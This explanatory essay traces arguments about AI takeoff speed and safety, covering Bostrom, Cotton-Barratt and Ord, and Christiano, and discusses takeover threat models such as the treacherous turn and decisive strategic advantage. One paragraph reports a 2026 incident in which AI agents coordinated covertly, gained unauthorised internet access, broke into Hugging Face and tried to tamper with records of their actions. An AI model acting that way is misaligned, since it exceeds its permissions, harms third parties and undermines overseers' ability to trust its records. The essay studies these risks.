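# How the view that slow AI takeoff is safer developed, from 2014 to 2025

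## What takeoff speed is and why it might affect safety

In AI safety research, *takeoff* is the transition from AI with roughly human-level general ability to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Guesses about how long it would take range from hours to decades. Many researchers, and some of the companies building AI, came to think that a slower takeoff would be safer because people would have more time to study dangerous systems and respond to them.

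The danger they have in mind is mainly a failure of *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. Developers train a modern system on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They then test it and correct the faults they find, but tests miss some. If the system is weaker than the people running it, they can usually fix a missed fault later, but a system able to out-plan them might stop them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, argues that a very fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve this problem of control, unless someone had solved it beforehand. It also acknowledges that such a fast takeoff may be impossible.

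### Where the clock starts and stops

In a 2014 piece for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured takeoff as the time from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They called it fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same start and end points in his book *Superintelligence* that year, but somewhat different time ranges. Others used different measures. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, defined takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles.

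Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from an earlier point, because he thought the more important disagreement was about the period between AI that is sub-human but already hugely influential and AI at the human level. He defined this period as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ending when it could automate all of them. In a companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guessed that the period would last about three years, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after that. But he expected businesses to take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, assuming the AI was aligned. His expectations can therefore describe a fast takeoff or a slow one, depending on which period is measured.

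### Why it might be fast

The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which then serve as a larger and faster research workforce and produce better systems again. Software matters most in this loop because a developer can put an improved program to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years to build.

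Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Researchers call the returns to research effort *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. At exactly 1 it continues at a constant rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain, because the estimates rest on limited data and stylised models, and experiments need computing power that may not grow as fast as the supply of AI researchers.

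An *overhang* could also make takeoff abrupt. This is a stock of unused resources, chiefly computing power, that could produce a sudden jump in capability once someone uses it. Davidson estimated that if nobody could train human-level AI by about 2035, the world would by then have enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems. Many copies of the first program good enough to exploit that hardware would therefore run from the start. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook from a French AI safety centre, applies the same idea to data. A large body of text or recordings might go unused until someone finds an algorithm that can learn from it.

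### Timelines, speed, continuity and the number of projects

People combine several questions when they call takeoff "fast" or "slow". In a hypothetical case that separates these questions, human-level AI arrives in 2035 and AI far beyond human ability follows five years later. Capability rises smoothly in between, and four companies stay within a few months of one another throughout.

If human-level AI arrived in 2055 instead and everything else stayed the same, only *timelines* would change, meaning how long it will be until AI reaches a given level. Timeline forecasts change a good deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047 in the latest large expert survey, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. A forecast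 of when AI will reach that level doesn't cover what happens afterward.

If AI arrives in 2035 and the transition takes five months instead of five years, still smoothly and with four companies level, the *speed* has changed. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists by mid-2028 and asks how fast physical technology would improve afterwards. On the fast view, vastly superhuman AI follows within months and soon delivers inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, progress also depends on factories and robots, and the world takes years to become unrecognisable. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or no faster at all. Cotra thinks this disagreement underlies most of the others about AI. For example, a six-month lead in AI is worth far more to a country if it translates into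 a lead of centuries in weapons.

*Continuity* is the absence of large jumps above the earlier trend. A five-year takeoff would be discontinuous if systems improved only a little for most of that time and then a single training run delivered nearly all the gain. It would be far more surprising than a steady takeoff of the same length. A smooth takeoff can also be short. Even without accounting for sudden jumps, Davidson put about 15% on a takeoff of less than a year and about 60% on one of less than five years. The forum post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to using "slow" to mean "smooth", and weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster in calendar time because AI at each stage helps build the next.

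In the last variation, the dates and the smooth curve stay the same, but one company has a three-year lead over everybody else, so the *number of leading projects* falls from four to one. Researchers call a world with several comparable projects or systems multipolar and a world with one dominant project unipolar.

In practice these quantities tend to move together. CeSIA points out that a fast takeoff favours a single leader because rivals have no time to catch up. Takeoff speed is also linked to timelines. If the difficulty of building human-level AI is fixed, a slow takeoff means that AI good enough to speed up research appears long before human-level AI and helps it arrive sooner. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive tasks by three years. Someone who wants both a late arrival of human-level AI and a slow takeoff may have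 to trade one against the other.

### A comparison and a forecast

The view that slow takeoff is safer holds that, other things equal, a longer takeoff makes a good outcome more likely. "Other things equal" means comparing two takeoffs that begin in the same year, with the same projects in the lead, and end at the same capability. This restriction matters because these factors vary with the length of the takeoff. Under this view, a slow takeoff could still end in disaster, and a fast one could still go well.

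Believing that a slow takeoff would be safer is different from forecasting one, and a person can do either without the other. Davidson expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower, which he thought it definitely should. Cotra suspects that many people who are unworried about AI expect human-level systems within a few years and a very slow transformation of the world after that. These people have no need to think a slow takeoff is safer, because they see little danger at any speed. Evidence that AI has so far improved smoothly helps predict what sort of takeoff to expect, but doesn't show whether a slow one would go better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that question had received too little discussion.

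### Four claims behind the position

More time helps only if people can use it. The position depends on four claims:

1. Weaker systems reveal problems that stronger ones will share.
2. Researchers and institutions notice those problems and respond.
3. Their response works before it is too late.
4. The added time does not bring larger harms of its own, through competition or through the spread of dangerous systems.

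Developers already learn from the failures of weaker systems. When they find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safety training, they patch it in the next version. A more alarming case came in 2026, when OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on computer-security tests, each supposedly in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This gave researchers an early look at the problem if much stronger systems would fail in similar ways, but they may not. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that confidence on this point should depend on how closely the dangers of a superhuman AI resemble those of an AI with, say, twice human ability.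 It suggests that engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a fault in time, but also that many small steps, each with a small risk, do not necessarily carry less total risk than one large step.

Another difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that stalls and uneven progress leave more occasions for something to go visibly wrong before a total loss of control. How people would respond is harder to predict. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds it plausible that gradual adoption would make everyone dismiss the worry as alarmist, since each year without a catastrophe looks like evidence that there will not be one. People may also stop checking for errors, just as someone who never verifies a calculator's sums by hand would miss occasional, subtle mistakes. The post still concludes that slow takeoff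 is safer on the whole, though not unambiguously.

### One month and eight years

Two hypothetical worlds start from the same human-level AI system on the same day and end with the same far more capable one. The transition takes a month in the first world and eight years in the second. In both, capability rises smoothly and the same few companies lead at the start.

A one-month takeoff would leave much less time for testing than an eight-year one. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. No run of that length would fit within a one-month takeoff, so the gains would have to come by quicker routes, such as repeatedly improving an existing model. A tester who discovered on the tenth day that the system conceals its mistakes would have twenty days to find out why, while the system kept changing. Eight years would be enough for thirty-two three-month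 runs in a row, or perhaps eight generations of system with most of a year to study each. But those years of testing would help little if the eighth generation failed in a way the first seven never did, so their value depends on weaker systems having the same faults as stronger ones.

Even in the one-month world, AI systems could help with safety research. But someone would have to check their work, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem. In computer security, AI might speed up both attack and defence, so that they keep pace with each other. Physical defences are slower. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. Eight years is enough time to build factories and stockpiles, but in the one-month world the response would almost certainly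 come too late.

The United States Congress passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, a case that *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses to show how institutions react to shocks. That is close to the fastest one could hope for, because the country was frightened and the bill mostly handed out money. If takeoff lasted one month, a law made at that pace could come many months after it had ended, so only measures prepared in advance would matter. Over an eight-year takeoff, a legislature could pass a law, see it fail in an actual incident and amend it, provided that legislators notice the danger and choose to act while their rules can still affect the outcome.

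Safety research itself is easier to quantify. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models takeoff as a period with some chance of catastrophe each month, during which safety research builds up knowledge that lowers that chance at every later level of capability. In this model, a lab going at full speed gives half its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. At that 5% share, with the lab's total computing power held constant, safety researchers would get the equivalent of a day and a half of the whole lab's computing power in the one-month takeoff and nearly five months of it in the eight-year takeoff.

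But a longer takeoff also has more months in which something can go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a one-month takeoff has a 50% chance of catastrophe. If people use what they learn during an eight-year takeoff to hold the risk to 0.2% a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 83%. If the risk stays at 1% a month, that chance is only 38%, which is worse than in the one-month takeoff. The two takeoffs are equally safe when the monthly risk in the longer one is about 0.7%.

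Competition can raise the monthly risk. Over eight years, rivals catch up with the leaders, developers license out copies of their systems, and each new project is another chance for somebody to make a fatal mistake. CeSIA adds that competing projects may rush to deploy and cut corners on safety. However, Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that several comparable projects would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, and that the world's safety would not depend on a single system. They thought it unclear whether this would be good overall. On the invented figures above, if eight years of rivalry kept the average risk over 0.7% a month, the one-month world would be safer, however much testing developers did in the eight-year world.

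## 2014: Fast takeoff as the main danger, and the first case for a slower one

Researchers argued for years about how fast takeoff would be before anyone wrote much about which speed would be better. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could improve its system so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected many projects to share in the progress, and he asked why the argument for such rapid improvement did not apply equally to other tools that help people build better tools. The exchange became known as the Foom debate, after a slang word for a sudden leap in an AI's ability. The collected essays of Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues also discuss whether brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains, could cause a sudden takeoff.

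### Bostrom's speeds and his equation

Bostrom took up the same question in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Brundage judged the book clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on long-term AI risk. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew the lines elsewhere, so a five-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and slow for them. Bostrom's claim that a slow takeoff is improbable therefore applies only to takeoffs that last decades or longer.

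Bostrom admitted that history offers no precedent for anything faster. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He nevertheless expected takeoff to be explosive, and he organised his reasons around a simple equation:

> Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It includes the work of the project's staff, useful work by the rest of the world, and whatever the system does to improve itself. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to turn that effort into higher intelligence. Doubling optimization power doubles the rate of improvement, and so does halving recalcitrance.

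Recalcitrance often rises as a system improves, because people make the easiest improvements first, but it can also fall. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at first with the corners and edges, harder in the middle, and easier again near the end when few gaps remain. He said the equation would remain qualitative until someone specified how to measure its terms.

The most important moment in his account is the *crossover*, when the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world do together. Until then, progress depends mainly on how hard people work. Afterwards, each gain in intelligence adds substantially to the effort that produces the next one.

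### Three ways the equation can play out

Suppose three systems each start with an intelligence of 1 and at first improve at a rate of 1 a year. Here *I* is intelligence and *t* is time in years.

If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, the system gains the same amount each year. Then d*I*/d*t* = 1 and *I* = 1 + *t*, which is linear growth.

If the system does all the work of improving itself, so that the effort equals its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*. Its intelligence grows exponentially, as *I* = e^*t*. With *t* in years, it doubles about every eight months for as long as these conditions last.

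Finally, suppose recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent finds each further improvement half as hard. Dividing effort *I* by recalcitrance 1/*I* gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*², whose solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*). The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so intelligence grows without bound as the end of the first year approaches.

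| Time from start | Constant effort | Effort equal to intelligence | Recalcitrance falling as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 months | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 11 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 12 months | 2 | 2.7 | no limit |

Bostrom noted that growth toward infinite intelligence would break down as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. But the system might become far more intelligent than people before then. Later researchers would say that the returns to research effort (*r*) are exactly 1 in the exponential case and greater than 1 in the third.

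Bostrom's illustration combines these patterns. He supposed that, before crossover, people put a constant effort *c* into a system and its capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of chips and software together. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which gives d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. From crossover onwards, the system's own effort is added, so d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity has grown a thousandfold just before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18, when human effort alone would have doubled it once.

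This result depends heavily on assuming that effort was constant during the years of steady doubling. If effort had also been doubling every 18 months, recalcitrance would not have fallen, and growth after crossover would be only exponential. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, even a system that did all its own research would improve only linearly. Bostrom offered the example as an illustration and said many other paths were possible.

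### Why Bostrom expected improvement to get easier

Bostrom thought it very unsafe to assume, as people tend to, that if reaching human-level AI is hard, going beyond it must be harder. The two steps may involve different kinds of work. Making the first brain emulation, for instance, might take hundreds of scanning machines and great advances in interpreting their images. Programmers could then improve the emulation by changing its software, for example by adding neurons to one region and seeing what happened.

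AI might also leap from below human level to far above it if its developers had everything ready except one idea, and then found it. Progress could also go unnoticed. Bostrom imagined an AI with two parts, one that uses specialised methods and one that reasons generally. As long as the general reasoner gives worse answers than the specialised methods, improving it doesn't improve the system's overall performance. Once it overtakes them, the whole system improves at the general reasoner's pace, without any extra effort from its developers.

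Even without better algorithms, a human-level system might quickly become much more capable by reading more or running on more hardware. Bostrom described a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed. It could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks, and would then know far more than any person. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy enough hardware to scale it up thousands of times, though scaling it up would cost far more if it already needed a supercomputer.

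Bostrom expected effort to rise at the same time. A promising system would attract more researchers and money, and after crossover the system would also work on improving itself. Either change could make takeoff quick, and he thought both were likely. He still concluded that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", because nobody knew how hard it would be to improve a human-level system.

### How a head start could become permanent

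Takeoff speed affects who ends up in control, because competing projects rarely reach the same point at the same time. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, and found that the leader was ahead of its nearest follower by roughly 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. If such gaps are typical, a project that completes its takeoff in a week will almost certainly finish before any rival begins. If takeoff lasts several decades, even the longest of these gaps would leave several projects competing at the same time.

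These cases are weak evidence about AI companies. They involve two superpowers and mostly large physical machines, and the follower often had help from espionage or published information. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer comparison, but found it hard to give clear examples of lags between them, because developers release software in stages and competing programs often do different things.

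A short lead can be decisive even if takeoff is not fast. In Bostrom's example, a project takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach crossover and three more to finish. Its closest rival is six months behind, so when the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of crossover. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader ends up far ahead because progress is much faster after crossover. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and starts downhill. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later argued that leads could be decisive in slow takeoffs too.

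Bostrom called a lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. A project with one could disable its competitors and form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of self-enforcing global rules.

Competitors can usually narrow a lead by copying the leader's ideas or hiring its staff. Bostrom thought this would be harder if the leader were an AI system. It would have no disgruntled employees to poach, and a competitor far enough behind might not be able to use the leader's discoveries even if it learned of them.

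Whoever has a decisive advantage may not use it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. But the United States did not build a world government by force. Bostrom thought that human leaders hold back from such gambles because they dislike risk, observe moral limits and cannot be sure what will follow. An AI might have none of these inhibitions, and would then be more likely to use its advantage.

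### Bostrom's mixed view of a slower takeoff

Bostrom saw a possible advantage in a faster takeoff, because it could leave one project in charge. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, summarises part of its chapter 14 in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), including the question of whether faster progress in computer hardware is desirable. Better hardware probably means a larger overhang and a faster intelligence explosion. Bostrom saw this as a benefit insofar as it made a singleton, with one project in charge, more likely. But people would have less opportunity to respond during the transition and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI could reach. Cheap hardware would also help small projects compete, and he expected these to be less careful about safety. Overall he thought faster hardware progress was bad, partly because it would also bring machine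 intelligence sooner.

He weighed a slower takeoff in the same way when he asked whether it would be good to develop brain emulations first. They might lead to a slower takeoff, which could allow better control. But it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, and he thought that seemed bad.

A singleton appealed to Bostrom because, by his definition, it can solve all major global coordination problems. His account of nuclear history shows what can happen without one. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would give up its monopoly and an international agency would control nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted by its opponents, and a costly and extremely dangerous arms race followed. A world with several superintelligent powers might have similar trouble agreeing on limits. But a singleton would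 be no improvement if a tyrant or a misaligned AI were in charge. On this view, a slower takeoff makes the technology easier to control but also makes it harder for the people who have it to coordinate.

Bostrom imagined that a moderate takeoff could lead to mass protests by workers who had lost their jobs to emulations, and to laws granting those workers benefits or a guaranteed income. The laws would bring only temporary relief unless the workers' supporters could build them into permanent institutions. He thought similar problems might arise in a slow takeoff, but that the upheaval of a moderate one might give small groups unusual influence.

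### Where critics thought the argument failed

Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) breaks the argument for a quick takeoff into ten steps. She supplied some of them herself, because she thought Bostrom's chapter assumed them without stating them:

1. Growth in intelligence is, by definition, optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. When AI reaches human level, its recalcitrance will probably fall or stay steady.
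3. Optimization power will increase after AI reaches human level.
4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay similarly high for a while before crossover.
5. A high ratio before crossover will produce explosive growth, or else crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster as the AI becomes more capable.
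8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. AI at crossover will therefore reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace did not think the argument worked. She considered step 5 the most controversial, the inference from increasing effort to the system soon taking over its own improvement. A participant in the group's discussion made the same complaint, pointing out that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the whole world in producing what they need.

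Her example of Google shows how far off crossover might be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the company makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is much too weak to cause an explosion. A 10% improvement in Google's products would make its staff nearly 10% more productive only if those products helped with almost everything the staff did.

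Grace also looked for evidence that extra money speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy in richer countries jumped around 1980, but she found surprisingly little relation between funding and measures of the technologies' progress. This was a single example that she had not studied closely, and an AI that does research is a different kind of input from a government grant. But the example counts against assuming that a surge of interest in AI would speed up progress by anything close to the same proportion.

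Others in the reading group doubted that human-level AI would have such large reserves to draw on. One asked why developers would build a machine that could read at great speed and not let it read most of the internet while it was still learning. Developers later trained language models on vast amounts of text long before the models approached human ability, much as this person expected. Bostrom had predicted the sudden gain only if the AI had not already absorbed that material, so the objection undermines only one of his routes to a fast takeoff.

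Hanson objected to the idea that one project could outpace everyone else. In a July 2014 post that Brundage quotes, he argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He could see no plausible way for one project to increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could reply that a system good at AI research might improve many modules at once. They and Hanson disagree about whether it could do so faster than all its competitors, who would be improving their own modules too. Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that intelligence might run into a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity, in which case more computing power and knowledge would not produce superintelligence.

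In a comment under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the group's next instalment, Grace applies the objection to Bostrom's lag argument. Before crossover, by definition, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. That suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast, so the leader has no obvious way to pull far ahead then.

Paul Christiano discussed how large a jump in productivity one project would need to gain a decisive advantage. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the reverse. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in ability would give its owner a decisive advantage, especially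 if it surprised most of the world. If the change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

So not everyone expected a fast takeoff, even among people worried about AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, revised until 2019) predicts a "soft takeoff" in which many sectors adapt together to gradual progress. None of these critics asked which speed would be safer.

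### Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case for a slow takeoff

On 12 August 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, published *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, a short paper by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. They asked which speed is more desirable, a neglected question, and gave three reasons to think a good outcome is more likely if takeoff is slow.

In 2014 nobody knew what form advanced AI would take, so a safety technique designed then might not apply to it. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study early versions of the technology and adapt their work to it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could make the work "several times more valuable".

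They considered it perhaps more important that far more people would do such work. As AI advanced, concern about it would spread, and because the danger would seem imminent, public support for safety might match or exceed support for work on climate change. The total amount of work might then grow to "perhaps hundreds of times" what people had done before. Some research has to happen in sequence because one result depends on another, so a thousand people cannot always do in a month what ten can do in years. But they expected the quantity of good work to outweigh this, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for work in sequence.

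If both guesses are right, the work would be worth six hundred times as much, because there would be two hundred times more of it and it would be three times as useful. But these are guesses about how a society would behave, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord offered no data for them. Bostrom had given several reasons why governments might fail to act. Officials might see the subject as taboo after religious or political controversy, industry groups might lobby to protect profitable businesses, and academics might unite against colleagues who raised concerns. More time would help with some of these problems, but it would also give industry groups longer to lobby.

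Their other reason was that a slow takeoff is more likely to be multipolar. Bostrom had counted this against a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord left open whether a multipolar outcome is better overall, but they thought that preserving something like the existing balance of power would give people more time to work on safety. They also thought that having several systems in the world would make a *treacherous turn* less likely to be decisive. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough.

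### Pushing for slow and preparing for fast

Cotton-Barratt and Ord claimed that a slow takeoff would bring much more safety work. From this they concluded that people who can influence how AI develops should generally push towards a slow takeoff, but that people doing safety research today should generally prepare for a fast one.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose researchers have done 1,000 researcher-years of safety work by the time takeoff begins. A fast takeoff leaves no time for more, while a slow one allows the total to reach 200,000. Suppose also that each doubling of the total raises the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points.

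A funder can now pay for an extra 100 researcher-years. If takeoff is fast, this raises total researcher-years by 10% and adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. If takeoff is slow, it raises the total by only 0.05% and adds less than 0.004 points. The extra work is therefore worth about 190 times as much in the fast case. Even a funder who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at one in ten should prefer research suited to it. Research suited to a slow takeoff is the better choice only if that chance is below about half a percent.

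On the same figures, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 200,000 is between seven and eight doublings, which adds about 38 percentage points. If a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of going well, a slow one has a 78% chance. Making a slow takeoff two percentage points more likely would then improve the odds of a good outcome slightly more than the 100 researcher-years would, even if a fast takeoff were otherwise certain.

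Both conclusions depend on how much people respond. If safety work only triples during a slow takeoff, the slow case is just eight points better than the fast one, and the funder's extra work is worth about three times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Someone who thought a fast takeoff had a one in ten chance should then prepare for a slow one instead.

When Cotton-Barratt posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked whether the advice to prepare for a fast takeoff depended on how likely people were to achieve alignment at each speed. Suppose the chance of success stays near zero until people have done a great deal of work, then rises steeply, then levels off. If a fast takeoff left researchers far short of the steep rise, an extra 100 researcher-years would achieve almost nothing. They would do more good in a slow takeoff, where the total work might have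 reached that point.

A reply under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post accepted that this called for an adjustment, but only a modest one. It argued that nobody had robust arguments about how hard alignment is, so it made sense to allow for a wide range of difficulties. The reply also called the S-shaped curve more plausible if each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the amount of work instead of adding to it. On such a scale, 100 researcher-years is a much bigger step from 1,000 than from 200,000. Even if the curve were fifty times steeper at 200,000, the extra work would still do about four times as much good at 1,000, in the fast takeoff. A steep rise on an ordinary scale would favour the slow takeoff more strongly, but a person would need to understand the problem very well to expect one with confidence.

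Another commenter thought a fast takeoff was too unlikely to be the focus, and suggested preparing for one that lasts a few years. They also argued that the first people to shape how society approaches a slow takeoff might have lasting influence. Unlike in the example, early work would then not get lost among the much larger amount that came later. The reply was that the right focus depends on how likely each scenario is and how much leverage people have in it.

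### Choosing designs that might slow takeoff

If people aim for a slow takeoff, that could also change which kinds of AI they should want. *Neuromorphic* AI imitates the structure of the brain, and people concerned about safety had argued against it because it would be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal architecture. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agreed that this difficulty would be bad in a fast takeoff. But a system that is opaque to people might also be less able to redesign itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They concluded that "we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic approaches".

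Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect. Suppose the invented chances of a good outcome, 40% in a fast takeoff and 78% in a slow one, were both ten points lower with a neuromorphic design because it is harder to control. The design would then have to make a fast takeoff about 26 percentage points less likely to break even. Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not estimate either effect. The commenter who doubted a fast takeoff thought neuromorphic AI might be safer because people already understand how humans work and how to balance power with them.

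For the same reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord were wary of how safety researchers talked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. They thought it made sense to study it as a precaution, but if researchers kept drawing attention to how powerful it could be, they might encourage somebody to build such a system and bring about the fast takeoff they feared.

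## 2018–2020: The case that AI progress would be continuous

Most of Bostrom's critics in 2014 looked for gaps in his argument for a fast takeoff. In February 2018, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace instead asked why anyone should expect AI to improve in a sudden jump when most technologies improve gradually. Grace's research project, AI Impacts, published a review of the arguments on 23 February, and Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* followed a day later. Grace says in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the two had basically the same idea at the same time. She wrote the arguments down because years of debate, much of it in private, had changed few minds.

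### Christiano's argument

Christiano reasoned in three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would.
3. Incredibly powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed radically.

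A worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build. Christiano also expected people to see advanced AI coming and invest heavily in it. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because the developer would have earned enormous profits during those six months.

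The argument depends much more on the claim that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. AI might instead have a threshold below which it is far less useful, just as a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river carries no traffic. Yudkowsky attacked the argument on these grounds in 2021. Christiano thought the historical record supported his own view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

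Christiano thought the two camps disagreed mainly about the years before very powerful AI. As he understood them, supporters of a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018 in which one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He pictured the same project in a world where weaker AI had already disrupted the economy and the balance of military power.

### Four-year and one-year doublings

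To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined takeoff speed by world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

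Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), while output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. In the table, both economies start at 100, and the fast one grows at an ordinary 3% a year until the year it doubles.

| Year | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 119 | 103 |
| 2 | 141 | 106 |
| 3 | 168 | 109 |
| 4 | 200 | 113 |
| 5 | 400 | 225 |

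In a slow takeoff, people would see four years of growth averaging several times the normal rate before the economy doubled in a single year. That growth could be uneven. An economy that grew at 3% a year for 28 months and then at 50% a year for 20 months would slightly more than double in four years. This would still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but people would have less than two years of obviously extraordinary growth as a warning.

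Christiano used doublings because his view of the future drew on the history of economic output. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on his blog, lists how long each doubling of output took. The one that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years. Later ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Doublings then lengthened to 20 years or more. No doubling in the list was more than three times as fast as the one before. Going straight from a 20-year doubling to a four-year one would be a sharper change than any of these, so even Christiano's slow takeoff could be very abrupt by historical standards.

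Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for a doubling that was not preceded by one taking four times as long. One medieval burst of growth came close but did not technically qualify, because output had already doubled once within the 1,200 years before 1200.

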